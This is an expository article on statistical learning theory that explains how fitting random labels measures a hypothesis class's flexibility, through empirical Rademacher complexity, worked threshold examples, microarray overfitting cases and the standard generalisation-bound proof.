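# Estimating the complexity of a hypothesis class from data with random labels

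## What makes a set of hypotheses too flexible?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule that works on past cases will also work on new ones. This depends heavily on the set of rules the learner chose from. A large and varied set will usually contain some rule that matches the data, whether or not the data contain a real pattern, so a good match is weak evidence that the rule will work on new cases. Theorists call this flexibility the set's complexity, or capacity. Since about 2000, they have been able to measure it directly by replacing the real labels in a data set with random ones, finding the rule in the set that fits the random labels best, and repeating the process. Better fits indicate a more flexible set.

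An extreme case comes from cancer research, where researchers hoped to use DNA microarrays to predict which patients would do well. A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation of this work. Each simulated data set held 20 profiles of 6,000 random numbers, which stood for gene measurements. The experimenters arbitrarily assigned ten profiles to each of two classes, picked the genes that differed most between the classes, and built a prediction rule from them. Because the classes were arbitrary, any rule would misclassify about half of all new profiles. Yet the rule classified all 20 original profiles correctly in 98.2% of the data sets and got only one wrong in the rest.

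All of that success was luck. Suppose a fair coin decides each of 20 labels. A single rule, fixed before the tosses, matches all 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If someone tries many rules and keeps the best, the chance of a perfect match depends on N, the number of different labellings of the 20 profiles that the rules can produce. Two rules that give the profiles the same labels count once. The coin tosses produce only one labelling, so the chance that one of the N matches it is exactly N/2²⁰.

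N gets large quickly, even for simple rules. A very simple rule picks one gene and a cut-off, then predicts one class above the cut-off and the other below it. Sorting the 20 profiles by one gene leaves 19 places to cut, and each cut works in two directions, which makes 38 labellings. Across 6,000 genes, and including the two labellings that give every profile the same label, the total is at most 228,002. The chance that some single-gene rule fits random labels perfectly is therefore up to 22%. Rules that combine several genes can produce far more labellings.

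### Training error and true error

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) sets out the standard framework. A *sample* is a list of n cases drawn independently from the same source, each with a *label*, here +1 or −1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that assigns a label to every possible case, including unseen ones. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules the learner chooses from.

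The *training error* of a rule is the share of the sample that it labels wrongly. Its *true error* is the expected share of mistakes on new cases from the same source. The learner can compute the training error but not the true error, because the source is unknown. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error. In the microarray simulation, the training error was nearly always 0 and the true error was 0.5, so the gap was about 0.5 and the rule did no better than guessing on new cases.

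The most obvious way to pick a rule is *empirical risk minimisation*, which chooses the hypothesis in H with the lowest training error. Whether this is sensible depends on H. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example in which each case is a number between 0 and 1, and its correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from there up. One available rule memorises the labels of the sample and answers +1 everywhere else. Its training error is 0, so empirical risk minimisation may well choose it, but its true error is one half. This is *overfitting*, where a rule matches chance features of the sample that will not recur. The pattern was simple and the labels had no noise, so the problem came from including memorising rules in H.

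But shrinking H may leave it with no accurate hypothesis. A class whose only member is "always answer +1" cannot overfit, and its training error is a fair guide to its true error, but both may be very high. Whether a class is too flexible depends on the amount of data. A class that easily fits 20 random labels will fit random labels poorly when there are enough cases, unless it can memorise the labels for any number of cases.

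### Why the gap must be small for every rule at once

Estimating the true error of a single rule fixed in advance is straightforward. The rule's mistakes on the sample behave like tosses of a biased coin, so by the law of large numbers the share of mistakes approaches the true error as the sample grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sample error and true error differ by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the sample size. With 1,000 cases, the chance of a difference of 0.05 or more is below 1.4%.

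The guarantee applies only to a rule fixed in advance. In his MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, Rudin warns that it does not apply to a rule that comes from "any reasonable learning algorithm". Every rule has some unlucky samples, on which it looks much better than it is. These samples are rare for each rule, but they differ from rule to rule, so when H is large, the sample in hand is likely to be unlucky for some rules in H. Empirical risk minimisation tends to select those rules because they have low training error. The selected rule's training error is therefore a biased estimate of its true error, as the survey *Deep learning* (2021) also stresses, and the law of large numbers alone cannot correct the bias.

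The standard remedy is to bound the largest gap in H. If every rule in the class has a gap below some value on this sample, then so does the rule the learner picks, however it was found. Theorists call this *uniform convergence*. For a class of N rules, the simplest argument adds up each rule's small probability of having a large gap. Rudin derives from this that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n). With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, this allowance is 0.039 for a single rule and 0.092 for a million rules. The increase is modest because the allowance depends on N only through its logarithm. With 20 cases, the same million rules need an allowance of 0.65, which is useless because tossing a coin already has a true error of 0.5.

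H has to include every rule on which the search could have ended, and people often forget part of the search. In the microarray simulation, for example, choosing the genes was part of choosing the rule. A common safeguard is leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets one profile aside, builds the rule from the rest, tests it on the missing profile, and repeats this for each profile. Simon reports that when the experimenters first picked the genes using all 20 profiles and cross-validated only the later steps, 90.2% of the data sets still showed zero mistakes. When they repeated the choice of genes inside each round, the median number of mistakes rose to 11 out of 20, about what guessing gives.

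Bounding the gap for every rule in H is more than the learner strictly needs, since only the gap of the chosen rule matters. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that critics often attack the theory on this point, because practical methods tend not to pick the worst rule in the class. However, the stronger bound holds for any method of choosing from H.

### Parameters, rules and labellings

Counting the members of H is a poor way to measure its size. A cut-off on one gene can be any real number, so there are infinitely many such rules, and the formula with ln N gives an infinite allowance. Yet on 20 profiles, these rules produce only 40 different labellings.

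Counting adjustable parameters is no better. The textbook counterexample, which Sterkenburg discusses, is a class of rules with a single parameter α. Each rule assigns +1 where sin(αx) is positive and −1 elsewhere. If the points are x = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and α is π times a whole number, the binary digits of that number determine the labels one by one. Some choice of α therefore produces any given labelling of any number of these points.

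What matters is the number of ways the class can split the sample, not whether its individual rules look simple. Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978, in a passage Sterkenburg quotes, that an arbitrary class with equally many hypotheses would have had the same guarantee as a class of simple ones. Even a very complicated rule is safe to consider if H contains few others.

The classic measure built on this insight is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a single gene have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no cut-off gives three points in a row the labels +1, −1, +1. The sine class has infinite VC dimension.

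Once the sample size n exceeds a class's VC dimension, the number of labellings the class can produce grows only like a power of n, whereas for an unrestricted class it doubles with every new point. According to Sterkenburg, the central theorem of the field is that a class has a finite VC dimension if and only if uniform convergence holds whatever the source of the data. This generality is also the weakness of the VC dimension, because it is defined by the most favourable set of points anywhere, which may be nothing like the learner's points.

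The sine class shows how much the two can differ. If the cases are moved to x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, the class can produce at most 512 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings, because the sine function repeats itself. It cannot give the first four points the labels +1, +1, −1, +1, for example. Its chance of fitting 20 coin-flip labels perfectly is therefore at most 1 in 2,048. With the cases at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it was certain to succeed, although the VC dimension is infinite in both settings.

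In practice the mismatch is less dramatic but still a problem. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, objects that allowances based on the VC dimension often overestimate the real gap and lead to "prohibitively large sample sizes". For some neural networks nobody knows the VC dimension, so an upper bound has to be used instead, which makes the allowance even looser.

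Counting the labellings available on the actual sample still ignores how much they differ from one another. A thousand labellings that differ on only a profile or two are much less likely to include one that nearly fits by chance than a thousand that differ widely. Adding up each labelling's probability of a near-fit gives the same total for both collections.

### Labels that carry no information

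A more direct approach is to measure how well the class can fit random labels. We keep the cases in the sample, replace each label with the result of a coin toss, and search H for the rule that agrees with the tosses most often. A single rule fixed in advance would agree with about half of them, so any agreement the best rule achieves beyond that comes from having a choice of rules. Koltchinskii similarly argues that a reasonable class should separate the two kinds of case when the labels are correct and fail when they are random, and that a class that succeeds both times is too large.

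This avoids the problems with counting. Duplicate rules add nothing, near-duplicates add little, and the number of parameters isn't used. In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) also point out that complexity is measured on the training data, so it can reflect the source of that data. For example, the sine class's limitations on the points 1 to 20 would lower its measured complexity there. The resulting number is usually called the *empirical Rademacher complexity*, after probabilists' term for fair ±1 coin flips.

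Wang, Do and colleagues (2007), in *Merging microarray data, robust feature selection, and predicting prognosis in prostate cancer*, ran a version of this check on real patient data. They tried to tell aggressive tumours from milder ones using measurements of more than 6,000 genes. One of their methods added genes one at a time until the rule classified every tumour correctly, which took 10 to 20 genes. Leave-one-out cross-validation put its error at 31%, no better than calling every tumour mild, since 19 of the 62 were aggressive. When they shuffled the labels among the patients 50 times, the method fit every shuffle perfectly, using 11 to 27 genes.

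Given that result, the perfect fit to the real labels is not evidence of anything, because it would have happened anyway. (Unlike coin-flipping, shuffling keeps the number of each label fixed. Statisticians also use shuffles in permutation tests, which address a different question.) The result does not show that the genes are useless for prognosis. A two-gene model from the same project had a cross-validated error of only 15%, though Wang and colleagues chose it after comparing several methods and numbers of genes, so its low error may again be partly due to luck.

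One set of coin tosses might happen to be unusually easy or hard to fit, so the quantity of interest is the average over all possible sets. A computer could go through all the sets for 20 cases, of which there are about a million, but not those for 100 cases, of which there are about 10³⁰. A *Monte Carlo estimate* instead averages the results for a limited number of sets drawn at random. An opinion poll works on the same principle, as does the training error of a rule fixed in advance, which is an average over n random cases that estimates the average over the whole source.

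Hoeffding's inequality applies here too. If each result is between 0 and 1, the average of 200 independent draws lies within 0.1 of the exact average with a probability of more than 96%, whether there are a million possibilities or 10³⁰. Further draws reduce only this error. They add no cases to the sample, and each requires a new search of H for the best-fitting rule, which Bartlett and Mendelson describe as hard for the classes that people care about.

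## How do random sign flips turn into a number?

A fixed rule matches about half of the coin tosses, so a raw count of matches is a poor measure of flexibility. A better scale gives 0 to a rule that matches half the tosses and 1 to a rule that matches them all. The standard formula produces this scale by multiplying the rule's labels by the random ones.

### The formula, term by term

Let σ₁, …, σₙ be the *random signs*, independent fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1, one for each case x₁, …, xₙ in the sample. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a hypothesis class H on these cases is

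R̂(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 if the rule h gives case i the same label as the coin, and −1 if it gives the other label. Adding up the products gives the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, and dividing by n puts the result between −1 and 1. A rule that matches 14 of 20 tosses and misses 6 scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, which uses this definition, describes the score as the correlation between the rule's answers and random noise. (It differs a little from the correlation coefficient of ordinary statistics, which first subtracts the averages. Here, a rule that always answers +1 gets a positive score whenever the coin lands on +1 more often than not.)

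The maximum picks the rule in H that best matches this set of tosses. Many texts write "sup", for supremum, because an infinite class may have no best member. With ±1 answers, a best member always exists, since n cases allow at most 2ⁿ labellings.

Finally, E_σ averages the best score over all 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of signs. Any single rule has an average score of 0, so averaging before choosing the best rule would give 0 for every class. The measure works because the choice of rule comes after the tosses, just as a learner chooses a rule after seeing the labels.

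The complexity is called "empirical" because the cases stay the same throughout. Without that word, "Rademacher complexity" usually means a further average over all samples of size n that the source might produce, which nobody can compute exactly without knowing the source.

### The two ends of the scale

Brown University's lecture slides *Rademacher Complexity* give the extreme values. A class with one hypothesis scores 0, because each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A class that can produce every labelling of the sample scores 1, because some hypothesis always matches the random signs exactly. All other classes fall in between, and adding hypotheses to a class can never lower its score.

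How much a new rule adds to the complexity depends on how different it is from the rules already in the class. On a sample of 100 cases, a class with one rule has complexity 0. Adding a second rule that differs from the first on a single case raises the complexity to 0.01, because choosing between the two guarantees a match on that case and doesn't help on the others. Adding the exact opposite of the first rule instead raises it to about 0.08.

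The score also depends on the sample. A class that contains every possible rule scores 1 if all the cases are different. If all 100 cases are identical, every rule must give them all the same label. The best rule then gives the label that came up most often in the tosses, and the class scores only 0.08.

### Why any training program can measure complexity

The formula looks as if it needs a special kind of search, but it doesn't. Suppose a rule gets a share e of the random labels wrong. It gets 1 − e right, so its correlation with them is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. This falls as e rises, so the rule with the highest correlation is also the one with the fewest mistakes:

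best correlation = 1 − 2 × (lowest training error on the random labels).

Averaging both sides over the tosses gives R̂(H). Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi (2004), in a tutorial also called *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, derive this identity and conclude that, for a given set of tosses, the computation is no harder than empirical risk minimisation. Any program that finds the lowest training error in H can therefore measure the complexity of H when run on random labels, and the user doesn't have to know how the program works.

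The identity also implies that if the complexity is R̂, the best rule matches a share (1 + R̂)/2 of random labels on average. For example, if R̂ is 0.4, it matches 70% of them.

*Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* states, however, that finding the best fit is NP-hard for some classes, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. A program that misses the best fit overestimates the error and therefore underestimates the complexity.

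### The algorithm

Put together, the procedure is short:

1. For each case in the sample, toss a fair coin. On heads, keep the true label, and on tails, flip it.
2. Find the hypothesis in H with the lowest training error on the new labels, and call that error e.
3. Compute 1 − 2e.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new tosses, and average the results.

For instance, if three rounds gave lowest errors of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, the correlations would be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the estimate would be their average, 0.4.

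*MCRapper* (2020), which applies the method to finding patterns in large data sets, calls the average in step 4 the "n-Samples Monte-Carlo Empirical Rademacher Average". Here n is the number of rounds, not the number of cases. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes the simulation as computationally demanding, since every round needs a new search.

Koltchinskii reached the relabelling step from a slightly different formula. He gave each case a random sign and added up a rule's mistakes on the *true* labels, counting a mistake as +1 if the case's sign was positive and −1 if it was negative. To get a high total, a rule should contradict the true label wherever the sign is positive and match it wherever the sign is negative. Finding the rule with the highest total is therefore empirical risk minimisation on a sample in which the true labels have been flipped for the cases with a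 positive sign.

In *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, Lozano turned this argument into a four-step procedure and used it to choose between classes of different sizes. The first step flips each label with probability 1/2. The second finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error on the new labels, and the third does the same for the opposite of those labels. The last step computes the signed average of each hypothesis's mistakes on the true labels and keeps the larger absolute value.

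Lozano needs the second fit only because his formula, like Koltchinskii's, takes an absolute value, so a strongly negative total counts as much as a strongly positive one. The algorithm above doesn't need a second fit. Lozano also uses a single set of tosses instead of averaging over many.

### Why the true labels drop out

Step 1 starts from the true labels, but the result doesn't depend on them. Whether a case's true label is +1 or −1, its new label is +1 with probability 1/2 and −1 with probability 1/2. Since the tosses are independent, the new labels are a sequence of independent fair coin tosses.

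We can also see this by looking at whole sequences. Suppose three cases have the true labels +, + and −. There are eight ways to choose which labels to flip. For example, flipping none gives ++−, flipping only the second gives +−−, and flipping all three gives −−+. Each choice gives a different sequence, so the eight choices produce each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. Starting from other true labels would only change which choice gives which sequence.

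Each label has to flip with probability exactly 1/2. If the probability were 0.1, the new labels would agree with the true ones in about 90% of cases, and a class that fits the real pattern would also fit the new labels well.

A program can therefore generate random labels directly, without using the true ones. For the same reason, two prediction tasks with the same cases and the same class have the same complexity. Given gene measurements for 62 patients, a class is exactly as complex for predicting whether a tumour is aggressive as for predicting whether the patient was born on a weekday. The number measures how much the class could fit by luck and doesn't show whether it contains a good rule for the real task.

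### A worked example: one cut on a line

The search requires a computer for most classes, but it can be done by hand for one-sided thresholds. In this class, each case is a number, and each rule assigns −1 to every case below a cut and +1 to every case above it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the same class as a toy example.

With three different numbers in increasing order, there are four places to put the cut, which give the labellings +++, −++, −−+ and −−−. The table shows how well the best labelling matches each of the eight possible sign sequences.

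| Random signs | Best labelling | Matches minus mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| +++ | +++ | 3 |
| ++− | +++ | 1 |
| +−+ | +++ or −−+ | 1 |
| +−− | −−− | 1 |
| −++ | −++ | 3 |
| −+− | −++ or −−− | 1 |
| −−+ | −−+ | 3 |
| −−− | −−− | 3 |

The last column adds up to 16, so the average is 2. Dividing by the three cases gives a complexity of 2/3. Calculating it from the errors gives the same result. The best rule makes no mistakes on four of the sequences and one mistake in three cases on the other four, so the average lowest error is 1/6 and the complexity is 1 − 2 × 1/6 = 2/3.

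With 100 cases, there are too many sign sequences to list, but this class has a shortcut. We sort the cases by value and add up their random signs from left to right. We call the total after k cases S_k, with S₀ = 0. This total is a fair random walk, which goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability.

Now put the cut just after case k. The first k cases get the label −1, so they contribute −S_k to the score. The rest get +1 and contribute Sₙ − S_k. The score is therefore Sₙ − 2S_k, and the best cut is at the point where the walk is lowest. The final position Sₙ averages 0, so the average best score is −2 times the average lowest point. A fair walk is as likely as its mirror image, which means that its lowest point is on average as far below the start as its highest point is above it. This gives

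R̂(H) = (2/n) × the expected maximum of a fair random walk of n steps, counting its start at 0.

The maxima of the eight three-step walks, in the order of the table, are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, which again gives 2/3.

The reflection principle gives the expected maximum for longer walks. If a walk reaches some height r but ends below it, flipping the part after its first visit to r produces an equally likely walk that ends as far above r as the original ended below it. The probability of reaching r is therefore the probability of ending at r or higher plus the probability of ending strictly above r. Adding this up over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that the expected maximum equals the average distance between the walk's start and end, minus the probability of ending above the start.

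With 100 cases this comes to 7.96 − 0.46 = 7.50, and the complexity is about 0.15. With 10,000 cases the expected maximum is about 79.3 and the complexity is about 0.016. The expected maximum also equals the number of extra matches gained by being free to choose the cut. The best cut matches about 57.5 tosses out of 100, or 5,079 out of 10,000, where a fixed cut would match half. The number of extra matches grows roughly as the square root of the sample size, so the complexity shrinks roughly like 1.6/√n.

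The result depends only on the order of the cases, not on their values. Ties would lower it, because cases with the same value always fall on the same side of the cut.

### Other versions of the formula

Published formulas for Rademacher complexity differ, and a reader who mixes them can easily be wrong by a factor of two or four.

Bartlett and Mendelson multiply by 2/n instead of 1/n and take the absolute value of the sum before looking for the best rule. Halving undoes the change of factor. With the absolute value, a rule scores as high for contradicting the tosses as for matching them, which has the same effect as adding the opposite of every rule to the class. If H already contains the opposite of each of its rules, the absolute value changes nothing, and Bartlett and Mendelson's number is exactly twice R̂(H).

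If a class lacks the opposites of some of its rules, no fixed factor converts the complexity defined here into Bartlett and Mendelson's version, which takes an absolute value and doubles the result. Taking the absolute value has the same effect as adding the opposite of every rule to the class. With their opposites added, the one-sided thresholds can produce every labelling of three cases except +−+ and −+−, and they get two out of three right on those. This raises the complexity from 2/3 to 5/6, and doubling gives 5/3. For a single fixed rule on 100 cases, Bartlett and Mendelson's version gives about 0.16, while the definition used here gives 0. In general, the absolute value can raise the complexity from R̂(H) to at most 2R̂(H) + 1/√n, before any doubling.

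Other authors apply the random signs to a rule's mistakes (1 for wrong, 0 for right) instead of its answers. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves that this gives exactly half of R̂(H), so a class that can produce every labelling scores 1/2. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi mix up the two scales when they give 1/2 as the complexity of a class that can fit any signs. Their own identity, applied to the quantity they are discussing, gives 1.

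Koltchinskii and Lozano's formula puts the random signs on a rule's mistakes and takes an absolute value, so the score still depends slightly on the true labels. If a class has only one rule and that rule makes no mistakes on the sample, the score is 0 whatever the tosses, because there are no mistakes to put signs on. If the only rule is wrong on all 100 cases in a sample, the score averages 0.08.

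## Why does fitting random signs limit the gap between training error and true error?

Suppose the real labels are coin tosses unrelated to the cases. Every rule then has a true error of 0.5, so a rule with training error e has a gap of 0.5 − e. Its correlation with the tosses is 1 − 2e, which is twice the gap. For the best-fitting rule, this correlation averages R̂(H) over the tosses, so the gap averages R̂(H)/2. One-sided thresholds on 100 cases have a complexity of 0.15, so the best-fitting threshold has an average gap of 0.075 on such labels.

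Real labels usually carry some information, so rules differ in their true errors and this calculation no longer works. The central theorem about Rademacher complexity covers every source of labels, with the loss of at most a factor of two. It bounds the largest gap in the class, averaged over samples, by the average complexity. A bound for a single sample needs an extra term, in case that sample is unlucky. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the standard proof, which compares the sample with a second, imaginary one.

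### A sample that nobody collects

The true error is an average over every case the source could produce, so it is awkward to compare with a training error based on n cases. Theorists therefore imagine a second sample of n labelled cases from the same source, called a *ghost sample* because nobody ever collects it. A fixed rule's error on the ghost sample may be above or below its true error, but equals it on average. A rule's gap is therefore the average, over all possible ghost samples, of its ghost error minus its training error.

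The proof needs the largest gap in H, and here it uses an inequality:

max over h of the average (ghost error − training error) ≤ average of the max over h of (ghost error − training error).

On the left we pick one rule for all ghost samples, while on the right we can pick a new rule for each, so the right side is at least as large. For example, suppose H has two rules, both with a training error of 0.1. In half of the ghost samples their errors are 0.2 and 0.4, and in the other half they are 0.4 and 0.2. Each rule then has a true error of 0.3 and a gap of 0.2, but picking the rule with the higher error on each ghost sample gives a difference of 0.3.

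This step loosens the bound, but it removes the unknown true error and leaves a comparison between two samples of the same size from the same source.

### Swapping twins

Pair the first real case with the first ghost case, the second with the second, and so on. Let mᵢ(h) be 1 if rule h mislabels the i-th real case and 0 if it gets it right, and let m′ᵢ(h) be the same for its ghost twin. The ghost error minus the training error is then

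(1/n) Σᵢ (m′ᵢ(h) − mᵢ(h)).

Suppose we swap the twins in one pair, so that the real case joins the ghost sample and the ghost case joins the real one. That pair's term changes sign for every rule in H, so the maximum over H may change. But both twins came independently from the same source, so the swapped samples were as likely to occur as the original ones. The maximum, averaged over all possible draws of the two samples, is therefore the same whichever twins we swap.

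We can even let coins decide. Toss one for each pair, and swap the twins if it lands on −1. This gives

E max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ (m′ᵢ(h) − mᵢ(h)) = E max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ (m′ᵢ(h) − mᵢ(h)).

The random signs determine which of the two samples each case belongs to. A rule does much better on the training sample than on the ghost sample if the signs happen to put most of the cases it gets wrong in the ghost sample. With few rules to choose from, this is unlikely to happen for any of them.

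### Where the factor 2 comes from and why it cancels

The last formula still contains ghost cases. To get rid of them, split the sum into a part with the ghost mistakes and a part with the real ones, and choose the best rule for each part separately. Two free choices do at least as well as one shared choice, so the right-hand side is at most

E max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ m′ᵢ(h) + E max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ (−σᵢ) mᵢ(h).

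These two terms are equal because the ghost cases come from the same source as the real ones, and a fair random sign is still equally likely to be plus or minus after we reverse it. The average worst gap is therefore at most twice the average of the largest signed sum of mistakes.

For 0–1 loss, which counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, another factor cancels this 2. If yᵢ is the true label of case i, the product yᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a mistake, so mᵢ(h) = (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2. Substituting this gives

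(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ mᵢ(h) = (1/2n) Σᵢ σᵢ + (1/2n) Σᵢ (−σᵢyᵢ) h(xᵢ).

The first sum on the right is the same for every rule and averages 0. In the second, −σᵢyᵢ is just another fair coin toss, whatever the true label. The average maximum is therefore R̂(H)/2, and doubling it gives R̂(H):

average worst gap ≤ average of R̂(H).

Many textbooks print the bound with a 2 in front of the complexity. Bandeira and colleagues include it because their formula applies to quantities between 0 and 1, such as mistakes. In the lecture slides *Foundations of Machine Learning*, Mohri converts the bound for rules that answer ±1, which removes the 2. Anyone who computes R̂(H) from ±1 answers and puts it into the formula for mistakes doubles the complexity term unnecessarily.

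Coin-toss labels show how much each step loosens the bound. For thresholds on 100 cases, the average worst gap with these labels is 0.075. Bringing in the ghost sample raises this to 0.108, which is the complexity of thresholds on 200 cases. Choosing separate rules for the two parts raises it to 0.150. A method that uses only the cases, without their labels, could not remove all of this slack, because its bound would have to hold for coin-toss labels too and so could not average less than half the complexity.

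### From the average sample to the one in hand

The result so far concerns an average over samples, but a learner has only one sample. *McDiarmid's inequality*, from 1989, limits how likely a single sample is to give a value far from the average. Suppose a number depends on n independent random inputs, and changing only the i-th input changes the number by at most cᵢ. Then the probability that the number is above its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²). The same bound holds for the probability that it is below its average by t or more.

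Replacing one case in the sample changes each rule's training error by at most 1/n and doesn't change its true error, so the worst gap in H changes by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the chance that the worst gap exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives an allowance of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same allowance for a single rule fixed in advance. A large class has a larger worst gap on average, but the limit on how far that gap can exceed its average doesn't depend on the size of the class.

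Bartlett and Mendelson state one of their bounds in this form, using the complexity averaged over all samples. Without knowing the source, a learner can't compute that average, but a second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces it with the complexity of the sample in hand. Changing one case can turn a +1 into a −1 in the sum, so R̂(H) can move by up to 2/n. This is twice as far as the worst gap can move, so the allowance is twice as large. If each of the two inequalities may fail with probability δ/2, the allowances are √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) and 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Together they give the theorem:

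**With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies true error ≤ training error + R̂(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).**

The probability refers to the draw of the sample. Everything on the right-hand side depends only on the sample, the class and δ.

### The bound in numbers

For the one-sided thresholds discussed earlier, with δ = 0.05, the table compares the amount the theorem adds to the training error with two other allowances. It assumes that no two cases have the same value.

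| | 100 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity R̂(H) | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| Confidence term | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| **Total allowance** | **0.56** | **0.057** |
| Allowance if the average complexity is known | 0.27 | 0.028 |
| Allowance from counting labellings | 0.31 | 0.038 |
| Average worst gap on coin-toss labels | 0.075 | 0.008 |

With 100 cases, the total is useless, because guessing by coin flip already gives a true error of 0.5. Most of the total comes from the confidence term, which would be the same for any class. That term stays about two and a half times as large as the other however many cases there are, because both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Reducing the confidence term to 0.1 takes about 1,660 cases.

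Two thirds of the confidence term is there because the average complexity is unknown. This part is unnecessary for thresholds, whose complexity is the same for every sample of a given size if no two cases have the same value. Without it, the bound on the gap between training error and true error falls to 0.27 for 100 cases and 0.028 for 10,000.

The row on counting labellings uses an older inequality by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, as stated in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi. The chance that some rule has a gap above ε is at most 4S·exp(−nε²), where S is the average number of labellings that the class can produce on 2n cases. Thresholds produce only 201 labellings of 200 cases, and the resulting allowance is smaller than the one from the theorem. So random signs, despite their advantages over counting, don't always give a tighter guarantee.

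### A limit from below

An upper bound could be safe but uninformative, like a weather forecast that always warns of rain. A class might score high on random signs and still have only small gaps. Koltchinskii gives an inequality in the opposite direction, which limits how far this can go. Converted to the definition of complexity used here, it becomes

average worst difference ≥ (average of R̂(H))/4 − 1/(2√n).

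The "worst difference" is the largest distance between training error and true error for any rule in H, in either direction.

The proof runs the swapping argument backwards. It first subtracts each rule's true error from its mistakes, which produces the 1/√n term. It then uses the fact that if a rule's errors on two samples are far apart, at least one must be far from the true error.

For a class that can fit any 100 labels, the complexity is 1, and the inequality guarantees that the worst difference between training error and true error averages at least 0.20. For thresholds, the right-hand side is negative at every sample size, so the inequality gives no information. It is more useful for following a class as the sample grows. If the average complexity stays above some fixed positive level at every sample size, the worst difference cannot shrink to zero, so uniform convergence fails for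 that source. However, the learner may not pick the rule with the large difference, so high complexity alone doesn't prove that a particular rule has overfitted.

### From a proof device to a measurement

The imaginary second sample goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory, published in 1971. This second sample is why their inequality counts labellings of 2n cases instead of n. Once the 2n cases are fixed, there are only finitely many labellings. For each one, random swaps are unlikely to produce a large difference between the two halves, and adding up these small probabilities gives the bound. Bartlett and Mendelson note that their proof closely follows the first step of this argument. They then keep the average maximum over the signs instead of replacing it with a count.

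Random signs were already a common tool in other parts of mathematics. Koltchinskii credits three works with bringing them into the study of how sample averages behave across a whole class: his own from 1981, Pollard's from 1982 and, above all, Giné and Zinn's from 1984. The signs made the proofs of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's results much simpler and helped establish versions of the central limit theorem that hold for a whole class at once. In all this work, the signed sum was an intermediate step in a proof, later replaced with something easier to calculate by hand.

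Around 2000, two groups used the signed sum directly, rather than only as an intermediate step in a proof. Koltchinskii observed that statisticians had made little use of the signs to draw conclusions from data, and proposed the signed sum as a penalty for large classes. He and several colleagues had used similar quantities in control theory in 1999. Bartlett and colleagues put random signs on the mistakes, multiplied the result by 2, and pointed out that it can be computed to any desired precision by simulation. For 0–1 loss, their quantity is exactly R̂(H), and their proof already contains the allowance with the factor 3.

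Bartlett and Mendelson then made the method easier to apply to complicated classes by proving how to work out the complexity of a class from the complexities of its parts. For example, if a class consists of rules with numerical outputs, adding all weighted averages of those rules leaves its complexity unchanged. They used such results to bound the errors of decision trees, neural networks and kernel methods without searching through the full class.

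*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step of a proof. The formal proof includes the swapping step, McDiarmid's inequality and the resulting bound. It uses the version with absolute values and the complexity averaged over samples. An earlier formal proof, by Bagnall and Stewart in 2019, covered only neural networks with a finite set of possible parameters.

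The inequalities were as expected, but the formal proof also requires a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit. The worst gap must be measurable, meaning that probability theory applies to it, before we can talk about the probability that it is large. This is straightforward to show if the rules can be arranged in a list, even an infinite one, but not for larger classes. Sonoda and colleagues solved the problem for classes whose outputs vary continuously with their parameters, by showing that a suitable list of rules gives the same maximum. Their solution doesn't apply directly to threshold rules, which jump from −1 to +1. But if only fractions are allowed as cuts, the threshold rules can be listed, and they still produce every labelling of a sample that they could with any cut.

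### When a good fit is evidence

Suppose two classes each contain a rule that labels all 10,000 cases in a sample correctly. The first class consists of one-sided thresholds. The best threshold would get about 49% of random labels wrong, so a perfect fit to the actual labels is remarkable, and the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the rule's true error is at most 5.7%. The second class can fit any labels, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its rule's true error.

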